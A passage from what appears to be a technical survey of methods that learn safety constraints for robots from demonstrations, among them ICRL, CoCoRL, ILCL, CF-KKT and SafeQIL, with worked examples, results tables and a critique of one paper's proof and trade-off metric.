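5. Go back to step 1, and continue for a set number of rounds.

In the wheeled-robot example, the first policy cuts straight across a hazard zone. No demonstration does that, so the network's score falls there. The next policy may find a shortcut through a second zone, and the network lowers its score there too. It would also lower its score for a safe shortcut that the demonstrator happened not to take. To limit this, Anwar and colleagues add a term that penalises the network for every trajectory it forbids, which is their way of preferring the smallest constraint.

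The researchers tested ICRL on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, with a forbidden region that began three units behind the starting point. Running backwards is easier for both robots, so an agent that pursues reward alone enters the region. ICRL matched the demonstrator on both robots, as did an adversarial imitation method that the researchers had adapted to use the known reward.

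The difference between ICRL and the adversarial method appeared when the researchers reused the constraints learned with Ant to train two other robots, a simple Point robot and an Ant with two disabled legs. Policies trained with ICRL's constraint performed as well as an expert. Those trained with the adversarial method's constraint committed no violations, but they earned less reward than an agent given no constraint, even though that agent's episodes ended when it committed a violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the adversarial method's constraint was too restrictive.

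ICRL's derivation holds only for deterministic environments, where an action always has the same result.

### Learning a range of possible constraints

ICRL produces a single score for each state and action, which doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Liu, Luo and colleagues proposed a variational version, VICRL, that learns a probability distribution over the score. For each state and action, a network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. For example, Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.03, so the second indicates much more confidence that the action is permitted.

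VICRL maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(\phi\mid\mathcal{D})\,\|\,p(\phi)\bigr).$$

Here $\phi$ is the permission score, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, and $q$ is the learned distribution. The first term is the ICRL likelihood averaged over constraints drawn from $q$. The second term measures how far $q$ has moved from a prior distribution $p(\phi)$, so it replaces ICRL's penalty on forbidding too much and controls the spread of $q$. The policy must satisfy all the constraints drawn from $q$, which makes it more cautious where there is little evidence.

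To test this, Liu, Luo and colleagues built a benchmark with five simulated bodies, each with a forbidden region, and two highway tasks based on recorded German traffic. The highway constraints were a speed limit of 40 metres per second and a minimum gap of 20 metres. Nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers obey, so the demonstrations came from agents trained with the chosen rules. The violation rate in the table is the share of test runs with at least one violation, and reward is counted only up to the first violation.

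| Task | Violation rate, ICRL | Violation rate, VICRL | Reward, ICRL | Reward, VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40% | 0% | 3,020 | 3,810 |
| Ant | 0% | 2% | 8,550 | 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Walker | 19% | 7% | 127 | 93 |
| Swimmer | 88% | 59% | 64 | 191 |
| Highway, speed | 31% | 24% | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Highway, gap | 41% | 31% | 2.2 | 4.6 |

VICRL's violation rate was significantly lower on five of the seven tasks. It was still far from safe on several of them, and it violated the constraint in more than half of the Swimmer runs. The adversarial method had the lowest violation rates on the highway, 14% and 19%, but its rewards there were −19.3 and −17.0, so it had largely stopped doing the task.

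Imperfect demonstrations made all the methods perform worse. The researchers added random actions to the HalfCheetah demonstrations until 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the rule. ICRL was the most robust, but its performance still dropped sharply at 80%.

### Demonstrators who want different things

ICRL and VICRL require the demonstrator's reward as an input. But drivers have different destinations and preferred speeds, and logs rarely record either. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore assume only that all demonstrators obey the same constraints. Their method, CoCoRL (convex constraint learning for reinforcement learning), describes each demonstrator by the expected totals of certain features over an episode, such as time spent near an obstacle.

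If every hidden cost is a weighted sum of these features, costs mix in proportion. Someone who follows policy A in half of all episodes and policy B in the other half has an expected cost midway between the two, so if A and B are both within the limit, the mixture is too. Every policy $\pi$ whose feature totals $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$ match some mixture of the demonstrators' totals is therefore safe:

$$\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_i),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i=1,$$

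where $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ are the demonstrators' policies. The region that these mixtures fill is called a convex hull.

Suppose the features are seconds spent near an obstacle and seconds spent above walking pace, and three demonstrators have totals of (0, 10), (6, 4) and (2, 6). A policy with (3, 7) is an even mixture of the first two, so it is safe whatever the hidden limits are. A policy with (0, 0) lies outside the hull, even though it looks more cautious. It would be unsafe if, say, the hidden rule required robots to keep moving to avoid blocking a doorway. Lindner and colleagues prove that the safe set is the largest possible without further assumptions, because every policy outside it breaks some constraint that fits the demonstrations.

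The guarantee concerns expected cost, so it allows rare disasters. It also depends on the demonstrations being safe, on features that capture the hidden costs, and on accurate estimates of the feature totals. The demonstrators don't have to be good at the task for the guarantee to hold, but the proof that CoCoRL eventually finds the best safe policy requires them to be close to optimal and to have varied goals.

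Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in a driving simulator at a four-way intersection. In one test, they learned the constraints from left and right turns only and then applied them to driving straight. In another, they learned the constraints among defensive drivers and applied them among aggressive ones. CoCoRL stayed safe in both tests and reached high returns with about 200 demonstrations. Methods that inferred a reward instead of a constraint usually avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances.

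CoCoRL's safety record is partly due to a fallback controller that stops the car before the intersection and gets no reward. The car used this controller when the optimiser found no policy in the safe set, which happened mostly when the set was small. Every policy the optimiser did find in the set was safe.

### What the learned constraint contains

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned constraint generally marks the *backward reachable tube*, which contains all the states from which failure is unavoidable. This region is larger than the *failure set*, which contains only the states where failure has already happened.

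If the wheeled robot heads for a hazard zone at 1 m/s in a corridor too narrow to turn in, it needs half a metre to stop with braking of 1 m/s² and two metres with braking of 0.25 m/s². At one metre from the zone, a robot with the stronger brakes can still stop in time, but one with the weaker brakes can no longer avoid entering it. The tube is therefore longer for the robot with weaker brakes, even though the hazard is the same.

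A demonstrator who never fails never enters the tube, because entering it leads to failure. Forbidding the failure set therefore produces the same optimal behaviour as forbidding the tube, and a learner can't tell from safe demonstrations which of the two is forbidden. Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal learner recovers the tube exactly. Their proof compares an unconstrained policy that visits every state with a demonstrator who visits every state outside the tube. A perfect classifier then forbids exactly the states that only the unconstrained policy visits.

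Real demonstrators don't visit every safe state, so a learned constraint may forbid safe places where nobody drove. Demonstrations of many tasks leave fewer safe states unvisited. The experiments therefore used an algorithm from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) that searches for one constraint to explain behaviour across tasks with different rewards.

Qadri and colleagues trained this algorithm on about 200 demonstrations of a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle, each with its own start and goal. One version of the car could change its speed and direction about twice as quickly as the other. For each version, the learned constraint resembled the tube that a numerical solver computed, and it was larger for the less agile car.

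This affects what happens when engineers reuse a constraint on another robot:

- **From a very agile robot to a clumsier one.** The tube is almost the same as the failure set, so the constraint transfers well. The new robot still has to train with it, since it needs to learn how early to brake.
- **From a clumsy robot to a more agile one.** The new robot avoids places that it could use safely, and may be unable to do its task at all.
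- **From a moderately agile robot to a clumsier one.** The new robot keeps clear of the old robot's tube, with a further margin for its own slower reactions. This is again more cautious than necessary.

In the ideal case all three transfers are safe, because the tube always contains the failure set, but they reduce performance. ICRL's successful transfer from Ant to Point is compatible with this result, because Anwar and colleagues based the transferred constraint only on the robot's position, not its speed or joint angles. Qadri and colleagues suggest such dynamics-independent features as one remedy. Another is to learn constraints from several different robots and keep only the region that all of them forbid.

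### Rules about order and timing

Some rules depend on what has already happened. "Stay out of the blue area until you have reached the green one" forbids the blue area at first and permits it later, so no function of the robot's current position can express it. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such rules as formulas in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

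ILCL alternates between searching for a formula and searching for a policy. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of formulas, combines and mutates them, and favours short ones. A formula's fitness is the share of earlier policies' trajectories that break it, or zero if any demonstration breaks it. Reinforcement learning then finds a high-reward policy that satisfies the best formula. The policy's state includes progress through the rule, such as whether the agent has already reached the green area. The algorithm can check a formula only at the end of an episode, so it spreads the cost of a violation evenly over all the steps.

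In one navigation task, 20 demonstrations were enough to recover the rule almost exactly. The true rule was to stay more than 0.2 units from red areas at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue areas until coming within 0.08 of a green area. The learned distances were 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081.

On new layouts, ILCL had the lowest violation rates of the six methods tested, but its rates were not always low. The hardest task was inserting a peg into a shallow hole while keeping the two in contact. The demonstrations used holes tilted by up to 10 degrees, and the tests used tilts of 45 and 90 degrees. ILCL's policies broke the true rule in 63.3% of these test episodes. Cho and colleagues point out that a single bad time step makes the whole episode count as a violation, and that their training method trades some safety for reward.

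A further check supports the second explanation. Among trajectories that fully obeyed one learned formula in the peg task, 11.2% broke the true rule. Most of the violations therefore probably came from policies that didn't obey the formula, rather than from errors in the formula. A real robot arm also inserted the peg into holes at three new angles, after four more hours of training for each.

### Learning a constraint without unsafe data

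All these methods except CoCoRL compare the demonstrations with policies that violate the constraint during training. Offline alternatives avoid this but usually need a stored set of possibly unsafe behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. Its method, CF-KKT, uses two sources of evidence.

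CF-KKT infers a constraint using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. Suppose a robot earns one point for every metre it moves forward, yet the demonstrator always stops at three metres. The reward is still rising there, so a constraint must be preventing further movement. In the KKT conditions, a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ measures how strongly the constraint $c\le 0$ opposes the rising reward. The condition $\lambda c=0$ allows $\lambda$ to be positive only where $c=0$, at the edge of the constraint. CF-KKT penalises a candidate constraint for departing from simplified versions of these conditions at each demonstrated step.

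The other source is simulated alternatives, or *counterfactuals*. The algorithm fits a dynamics model to the demonstrations, then randomly changes the actions in 24-step stretches, making 64 versions of each. It uses the model to predict where each version leads and estimates the reward from there onwards. If an alternative does better than the demonstrator's own actions, the algorithm treats it as forbidden, because an optimal demonstrator would otherwise have chosen it. This inference depends on the quality of the demonstrator and the model, but in tests on five simulated tasks, at least 92% of the selected alternatives on every task contained a truly forbidden state.

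Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an offline method that also trains on 200,000 steps of lower-quality behaviour, some of it unsafe. The table gives the average number of violating steps in a 1,000-step episode.

| Task | Hidden limit on | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
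| HalfCheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The results varied widely between the ten seeds, especially for ICSDICE. The claim that no unsafe data is needed also applies only to learning the constraint. Zhang and colleagues trained the final policies on the lower-quality data after removing the steps that violated the learned constraint.

Far less data may be enough if the form of the constraint is known. A related method started with only the information that HalfCheetah had to stay ahead of some position. From one demonstration, it estimated the limit as −2.98, when the true value was −3. For Ant, the same procedure gave −2.05, which forbids a strip of safe ground almost one unit wide.

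### Constraints that are too wide or too narrow

Zhang and colleagues also trained constraints with each source of evidence separately. They measured the share of steps in the lower-quality data that each constraint permitted and compared it with the share that was truly safe.

| Task | Truly safe | Counterfactuals only | KKT conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
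| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With counterfactuals alone, the constraint was so wide that it rejected everything. The HalfCheetah and Walker policies had no violations, but their returns were −3 and −6, compared with 2,338 and 410 for the full method. A perfect safety score with almost no return usually means the constraint is too wide. Low return doesn't guarantee safety, however, since on the Ant task with limited joint speeds, the same approach lost most of its return and still averaged 163 violating steps.

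The KKT conditions alone usually gave a constraint that was too narrow, because the demonstrations provide little information about places the demonstrator never went. Cho and colleagues interpret higher returns than a skilled demonstrator's as evidence that the policy violates the constraint, either because the method failed to learn it or because policy training failed to enforce it.

A learned constraint can also be too strict in some states and too lenient in others. The full method permitted too few steps on all five tasks, yet violations continued. On Walker, the learned score ranked a safe state as safer than an unsafe one only about 70% of the time, so the constraint rejected many safe states and allowed unsafe ones. On HalfCheetah, the ranking was over 99% accurate, so the 54 remaining violations per episode probably resulted more from how the policy was trained.

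Engineers rarely have the true labels needed for these measurements, but they can hold back some safe demonstrations and check whether the learned constraint rejects any of them. A rejection would show that the constraint forbids too much. The same check can't detect a constraint that forbids too little, because safe demonstrations contain no unsafe steps to test it on.

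## Penalising states the demonstrations do not cover

Safe demonstrations are often consistent with several constraints, which makes it hard to infer what the demonstrator was avoiding. A learner can instead treat any state unlike the demonstrated ones as possibly unsafe. This doesn't produce an explicit constraint that engineers could inspect or transfer to another robot, but the learner can still learn to stay near familiar states and return to them after a mistake.

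### Adversarial imitation as a safety method

The simplest version of this idea is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed in 2016. GAIL trains a policy alongside a *discriminator*, a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the policy's. Its output $\phi(s,a)$ is close to 1 for pairs that look demonstrated and close to 0 for the rest. The policy learns by reinforcement learning in the environment, with a reward such as $\log\phi(s,a)$ that rises as its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's.

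GAIL aims to match the demonstrator's *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi),\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C]=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

The second formula implies that two policies with the same occupancy have the same expected cost under any cost function. In principle, GAIL could therefore make a policy as safe as its demonstrator without learning anything about the constraint.

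Matching the demonstrator only approximately gives much less protection. The adversarial imitator in the first section, a version of GAIL, had an average cost of 44.8 on PointGoal1. That is about 4.5% of an episode's 1,000 steps, so it could have matched the demonstrator for the other 95.5%. The discriminator also can't distinguish harmless differences from dangerous ones, so driving a little slower than the demonstrator may lower the reward as much as crossing the edge of a hazard zone.

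Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, present SCOPIL, an algorithm that maximises task return while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the policy close to the demonstrator's. They acknowledge that even small departures from the demonstrator may be harmful. Their measure of closeness is essentially the behaviour cloning loss with a bonus for varied actions, so it covers only demonstrated states and cannot guide the robot once it leaves them.

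### How SafeQIL scores an unfamiliar state

Papadopoulos and Vouros designed their 2026 method, SafeQIL, to provide that guidance. The learner trains online and receives the task reward but not the cost. Its discriminator $\phi(s)$ takes only states as input, so an unusual action in a familiar state carries no direct penalty. The robot can therefore improve on the demonstrator's driving as long as it stays in familiar states.

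SafeQIL also scores each step separately. ICRL multiplies the step scores of a whole trajectory, so 1,000 steps that each score 0.99 give a total of 0.00004. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that multiplying discourages the robot from recovering after a bad step, because the total stays low however safe the later steps are.

The method works through *Q values*. $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. SafeQIL calculates this total from a mixed reward,

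$$R_t=\phi(s_t)\,r_t+\bigl(1-\phi(s_t)\bigr)\log\phi(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward. In a familiar state the robot mostly collects the task reward, and in an unfamiliar one it mostly collects a penalty. The logarithm is −0.1 when $\phi$ is 0.9, −0.7 when it is 0.5 and −4.6 when it is 0.01. An action that leads from an unfamiliar state back to familiar ones ends the penalties, so it has a higher Q value than one that leads further away.

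The discriminator's output is not the probability that a state is safe. The training compares equal numbers of demonstrated states and states from the robot's own past, so an ideal discriminator outputs

$$\phi^*(s)=\frac{d_{\text{demo}}(s)}{d_{\text{demo}}(s)+d_{\text{robot}}(s)},$$

where the two $d$ terms measure how often each source contains the state. A perfectly safe state that the robot visits as often as the demonstrator scores only 0.5.

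This also affects the balance between the task and the penalty. An agent that pursues only reward on PointGoal1 earns about 27.5 points in 1,000 steps, or 0.027 per step. In the mixed reward, moving to a state with a $\phi$ of 0.6 instead of 0.5 reduces the weighted penalty by 0.14 per step, about five times the task reward. SafeQIL may therefore behave more like an imitator than its formula suggests.

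### The upper bound and the training loop

The second part of SafeQIL is an upper limit on the Q values of unfamiliar states. For each state that the robot has visited, the algorithm finds a matching demonstrated state and calculates

$$\hat Q=r^*+\gamma\,Q'(s'^*,a'^*).$$

Here $r^*$ is the reward the demonstrator received in the matched state, and $Q'(s'^*,a'^*)$ is the estimated value of the demonstrator's next step. The aim is to keep an unfamiliar state from looking more promising than a demonstrated one.

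The *critic* is the network that estimates Q values. Its loss for one of the robot's own steps is

$$L=(1-\phi)\bigl[\max(Q-\hat Q,\,0)\bigr]^2+(1-\phi)(Q-y_{\text{safe}})^2+\phi\,(Q-y_{\text{task}})^2,$$

with the two targets

$$y_{\text{safe}}=\log\phi+\gamma Q'(s',a'),\qquad y_{\text{task}}=r+\gamma\bigl[Q'(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\bigr].$$

The first part of the loss penalises only values above the limit. The other two pull the estimate towards the penalty and the task reward, each combined with the estimated value of the next step. The term with $\alpha$ is a bonus for varied actions and comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), the reinforcement learning algorithm SafeQIL builds on. A separate loss on the demonstrations pulls the value of each recorded step towards its reward plus the value of the next recorded step.

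The training loop has five steps:

1. Take one action in the environment and store the state, action, task reward and next state.
2. Draw 256 of the robot's stored steps and 256 demonstrated steps.
3. Match each of the robot's states with a demonstrated state and calculate $\hat Q$.
4. Update the discriminator, then the critic.
5. Update the policy to favour actions with high Q values, and repeat.

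Papadopoulos and Vouros ran this loop for a million steps. In practice, the algorithm uses two critics and sets $Q'$ to the lower of the estimates from slowly changing copies of them. The robot has to enter dangerous states during training to learn their values, so the method needs a simulator or a place where mistakes are harmless.

### One update with numbers

Suppose the wheeled robot has drifted towards a hazard zone, into a state with $\phi=0.2$. It steers back towards a demonstrated route and earns a task reward of 0.02. The next state is close to the target and has an estimated value of 5. The current estimate of the action's value is $Q=4$, and the discount factor is 0.99. We take the bonus for varied actions as zero. The matched demonstrated state had a reward of 0.01 and a next-state value of 2, so $\hat Q=0.01+0.99\times 2=1.99$.

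| Part of the loss | Weight | Target | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 0.8 | At most 1.99 | 0.8 × 2.01² = 3.23 |
| Safety penalty | 0.8 | −1.61 + 4.95 = 3.34 | 0.8 × 0.66² = 0.35 |
| Task reward | 0.2 | 0.02 + 4.95 = 4.97 | 0.2 × 0.97² = 0.19 |

The total is 3.77. The first two parts push the estimate down and the last pushes it up, so the update lowers it. If the targets stayed fixed, repeated updates would bring it to

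$$\frac{0.8\times1.99+0.8\times3.34+0.2\times4.97}{1.8}\approx2.92.$$

Without the bound, the estimate would settle at 3.67. The bound therefore lowers the estimate considerably but doesn't enforce the limit of 1.99. The bound would have no effect on an action that led deeper into the hazard zone if its value was already below 1.99.

### Does the theory justify the bound?

Papadopoulos and Vouros support the bound with a theorem. It assumes that every state is either familiar or unfamiliar and that the safety reward is never positive. Under these conditions, they argue, the value of an unfamiliar step can't exceed the lowest value among the relevant demonstrated steps.

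The proof has a gap when an unfamiliar state leads back to a valuable demonstrated one. Suppose a demonstration passes through three states, earning 1, 1 and 10 points, and then ends. Without discounting, the states' values are 12, 11 and 10. A robot in an unfamiliar state receives a penalty of 1 and moves to the first demonstrated state. The value of that step is $-1+12=11$, higher than the lowest demonstrated value of 10.

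The proof is correct that the immediate penalty is no better than any demonstrated reward. But it wrongly assumes that the robot's whole future also has the lowest demonstrated value, when the robot may rejoin the route at a better point.

The theorem can be read more narrowly, because its comparison is restricted to the closest demonstrated states that the robot can reach. If that means the state where the robot rejoins the route, the example is consistent with the theorem, since 11 is less than 12. But the state that looks most similar may be further along the route and have a lower value. The proof also assumes that no policy can do better than the demonstrator from a demonstrated state, which is doubtful for a person steering by keyboard.

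The bound is therefore best seen as a deliberate bias against unfamiliar states. Papadopoulos and Vouros say they add the inequality to the loss as a penalty because it may fail when the discriminator outputs probabilities. The bias doesn't have to prevent recovery, because all actions in a given state share the same limit. An action that leads back to safety keeps a higher value than one that doesn't, although the gap between them shrinks.

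Papadopoulos and Vouros describe the algorithm's matching state as the closest demonstrated state, but their formula selects the one with the *lowest* cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the printed formula picks the least similar state. They may have meant to minimise cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, but the sentence accompanying the formula has the same wording. Anyone reproducing the results should check this step in the released code.

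Even the intended version is crude, because cosine similarity ignores magnitude. Two states match perfectly if every reading in one is double the corresponding reading in the other. Papadopoulos and Vouros list the simple matching rule as a limitation, along with the method's dependence on good coverage and a well-calibrated discriminator.

### Results on four tasks

Papadopoulos and Vouros trained each imitation method on the same 40 human demonstrations per task, with three seeds, and ran 40 test episodes per seed. SAC-GAIL is a version of GAIL that uses SAC to train the policy and receives no task reward. SAC and PPO optimise only the task reward and use no demonstrations.

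The table lists ICRL twice, once with its own best settings and once with the best settings for VICRL, a related variational method. It also lists PPO, which both methods use to train their policies, with each group of settings. Each cell gives the average return, then the average cost and its standard deviation across seeds.

| Method | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
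| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34 ± 3 | 27.1 / 29 ± 8 | −3.8 / 70 ± 73 | −0.6 / 57 ± 30 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 / 45 ± 19 | 11.9 / 34 ± 28 | 0.1 / 98 ± 82 | 0.8 / 88 ± 11 |
| ICRL, own settings | 23.2 / 63 ± 10 | 28.4 / 178 ± 7 | 0.3 / 222 ± 174 | 0.0 / 203 ± 37 |
| ICRL, VICRL settings | −0.5 / 43 ± 35 | 8.2 / 34 ± 17 | −15.8 / 146 ± 24 | 1.2 / 179 ± 61 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63 ± 11 | 26.3 / 5 ± 1 | −14.1 / 35 ± 23 | −9.1 / 56 ± 71 |
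| SAC, reward only | 27.5 / 49 ± 2 | 58.8 / 392 ± 4 | 19.5 / 299 ± 21 | 1.5 / 245 ± 29 |
| PPO, ICRL settings | 23.6 / 61 ± 8 | 43.2 / 250 ± 218 | 11.7 / 460 ± 7 | 0.4 / 317 ± 53 |
| PPO, VICRL settings | 26.7 / 57 ± 2 | 32.6 / 409 ± 3 | 11.7 / 432 ± 40 | 0.7 / 239 ± 23 |
| Human demonstrator | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower average cost than SAC on every task, but none of the imitation methods came close to the human's safety on all four. Only one of these methods' 20 results, VICRL's on PointCircle2, is within the cost limit of 25 that Ji and colleagues used in their tests.

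On PointGoal1, SafeQIL had a return of 5.27 and a cost of 34.22, while the human had a return of 11.39 and no cost. SafeQIL's cost was 30% lower than SAC's, but its return was 81% lower. Its cost per point of return was about 6.5, compared with 1.8 for SAC, so part of its lower cost may come from making less progress rather than from driving more carefully. SafeQIL's average cost was also lower than SAC-GAIL's, but SAC-GAIL's runs varied so much that three seeds are too few to establish a difference.

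ICRL and VICRL had high returns on PointGoal1, except for ICRL with VICRL's settings. Their costs of about 63 were no lower than PPO's, so their learned constraints seem to have had little effect. VICRL did much better on PointCircle2, where the only constraint is a boundary. Its return was close to SafeQIL's, and its cost was less than a fifth as high. A constraint that depends mainly on position may be easier to infer than one involving many scattered hazards.

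The two Car tasks were harder for all the imitation methods. SafeQIL's returns were negative on both, far below the human's. Its cost on CarButton1 averaged 70 but varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 73, and since costs can't be negative, at least one of the three runs must have averaged more than 140.

These results may also be better than an engineer could expect in practice, because Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned each imitation method on each task to improve its balance of cost and return. This tuning requires the true costs, which nobody can observe under the problem's assumptions.

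### The trade-off ratio

To choose the best method on each task, Papadopoulos and Vouros compare the share of cost that a method removes with the share of return that it loses, using SAC as the baseline:

$$\rho=\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta R},\qquad \Delta C=\frac{C_{\text{SAC}}-C}{C_{\text{SAC}}},\qquad \Delta R=\frac{R_{\text{SAC}}-R}{R_{\text{SAC}}}.$$

A higher ratio is supposed to be better, and a method that costs more than SAC counts as unsafe and gets no score. The pessimistic version replaces each average cost with the average plus one standard deviation, and each average return with the average minus one standard deviation, for both the method and SAC. The results on CarPush2 show how misleading the ratio can be:

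| Method on CarPush2 | Cost removed | Return lost | Ratio from averages | Pessimistic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-GAIL | 64% | 49% | 1.30 | 0.58 |
| ICRL, VICRL settings | 27% | 23% | 1.16 | 0.23 |
| SafeQIL | 77% | 141% | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| ICRL, own settings | 17% | 100% | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| VICRL | 77% | 703% | 0.11 | 0.04 |

ICRL with VICRL's settings scores more than twice as high as SafeQIL on the averages, although it removes only 27% of the cost, compared with SafeQIL's 77%. ICRL's remaining cost of 179 is about seven times a limit of 25. The ratio does not include a cost limit, so a small improvement in safety can score well if it reduces return only slightly.

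SAC's return on CarPush2 is only 1.5, which makes the percentages for return unstable. SafeQIL's return is about 2.1 points lower than SAC's, less than a tenth of the gap on PointGoal1, yet this counts as a loss of 141%. The human demonstrator has no cost and a return of 7.46, which removes 100% of SAC's cost and increases the return by 397%. Because the increase counts as a negative loss, the human's ratio is −0.25, lower than that of every learned policy, even though the human's performance is the safest and most successful.

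The ratio can also reward doing nothing. On PointGoal1, a robot that stayed still outside the hazard zones would have no cost and no return, so its ratio would be 1, compared with SafeQIL's winning ratio of 0.38.

The pessimistic version corrects the order of SafeQIL and ICRL on CarPush2, but it keeps the same formula and most of its defects. Papadopoulos and Vouros call its estimates worst-case bounds, but they allow for only one standard deviation. If results followed a normal distribution, about one training run in six would have a cost above the bound. On CarButton1, SAC-GAIL wins on the averages, 0.68 to 0.64, but SafeQIL wins on the pessimistic ratio, 0.39 to 0.34.

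### Which parts of SafeQIL matter

Papadopoulos and Vouros also removed parts of SafeQIL one at a time and retrained it on PointGoal1. The last column of the table shows their ratio, calculated from the average results.

| Version | Return | Cost | Ratio from averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 34 ± 3 | 0.38 |
| No state matching for the bound | 3.7 ± 2.5 | 30 ± 19 | 0.45 |
| No upper bound | 4.3 ± 4.4 | 29 ± 14 | 0.49 |
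| Bound as an exact target instead of a maximum | −10.6 ± 7.8 | 15 ± 9 | 0.49 |
| No penalty for unfamiliar states | 1.1 ± 0.9 | 45 ± 5 | 0.09 |
| No separate loss on demonstrations | −3.7 ± 1.0 | 8 ± 4 | 0.73 |
| No task-reward target for the robot's own steps | 2.7 ± 1.8 | 15 ± 14 | 0.76 |

The penalty for unfamiliar states has the clearest benefit. Without it, cost rises to 45, close to SAC's 49, and return also falls.

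The evidence for the upper bound is weaker. Removing the bound lowers the average cost from 34 to 29 and slightly lowers the return, but both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that the bound makes results more consistent. The full method's smaller spread fits this, but a spread estimated from three runs is unreliable. Removing state matching also gives a similar result, which offers little reason to think that choosing the right demonstrated state makes much difference on this task.

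Five of the six reduced versions have a higher ratio than the full method, including two with negative returns. Of those five, only the version without the loss on demonstrations and the version without the task-reward target also have a higher pessimistic ratio. The full method has the highest return, so it may still be preferable when task performance matters. The version without the task-reward target would be the more useful starting point for an engineer with a strict cost limit, because its average cost is below 25 and its return is positive.

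## Learning a cost from trajectories labelled unsafe

SafeMIL and OSIL, both by Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, learn offline from a large set of unlabelled trajectories and a small set labelled unsafe. They estimate a cost for every step from the difference between the two sets. Unlike SafeQIL and most inverse constraint methods, they don't need the task reward or an environment to practise in.

Labelling 50 episodes of 1,000 steps each takes 50 judgements if each episode gets one label, and 50,000 if every step does. Judging a whole episode can also be easier. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. This may be fine at low speed, but the same movement would be unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. It is hard to write a fixed cost for time out of lane that covers both cases, but a person watching the drive can accept or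 reject it.

### Which steps were to blame?

An unsafe label applies to the whole trajectory, so it doesn't identify which steps were unsafe. If the wheeled robot spends 37 of its 1,000 steps in hazard zones, the other 963 steps are also labelled unsafe.

The simplest approach gives every step the label of its trajectory and trains a classifier on the steps. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, show that the ideal classifier then estimates the probability that a step is safe as

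$$p_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{good}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{good}}(s,a)+d_{\text{bad}}(s,a)},$$

where the two $d$ terms measure how often the step occurs in safe and unsafe trajectories. A harmless step therefore counts as unsafe if it occurs mostly in unsafe trajectories. Suppose that reckless drivers tend to follow the north wall before they cut through a hazard zone. If the steps along the wall occur 40 times in unsafe drives and 10 times in safe ones, their estimated probability of being safe is 0.2, and the learner will avoid the wall as well as the zone. Chirra and colleagues expect such errors to shrink with more data or shorter labelled segments, but they can rule them out only when every step has its own label.

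How much this matters depends on the task. Chirra and colleagues used a program to supply the labels in their experiments. It gave one label per episode on the Circle and velocity tasks, but labelled every step on the Goal and Push tasks, because the robot touches the small obstacles in those tasks only briefly.

As a compromise, Low and colleagues label each episode at checkpoints. If an episode is still acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the violation happened between those steps. With 1,000 labelled episodes and a checkpoint every 20 steps, their method had an average cost of 21.3 on HalfCheetah, within the limit of 25. With only a label at the end of each episode, the average cost was 50.8 even with 5,000 episodes, though it varied widely between runs. On Ant, end-of-episode labels worked about as well as checkpoints.

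Both of these methods train online and can request labels for the current policy's behaviour. SafeMIL and OSIL must use a fixed set of recordings to infer which steps made a trajectory unsafe.

### SafeMIL: comparing bags

SafeMIL uses *multiple-instance learning*, in which labels apply to groups of examples, called *bags*. A bag is positive if at least one example in it is positive, so a positive label doesn't identify which examples are positive.

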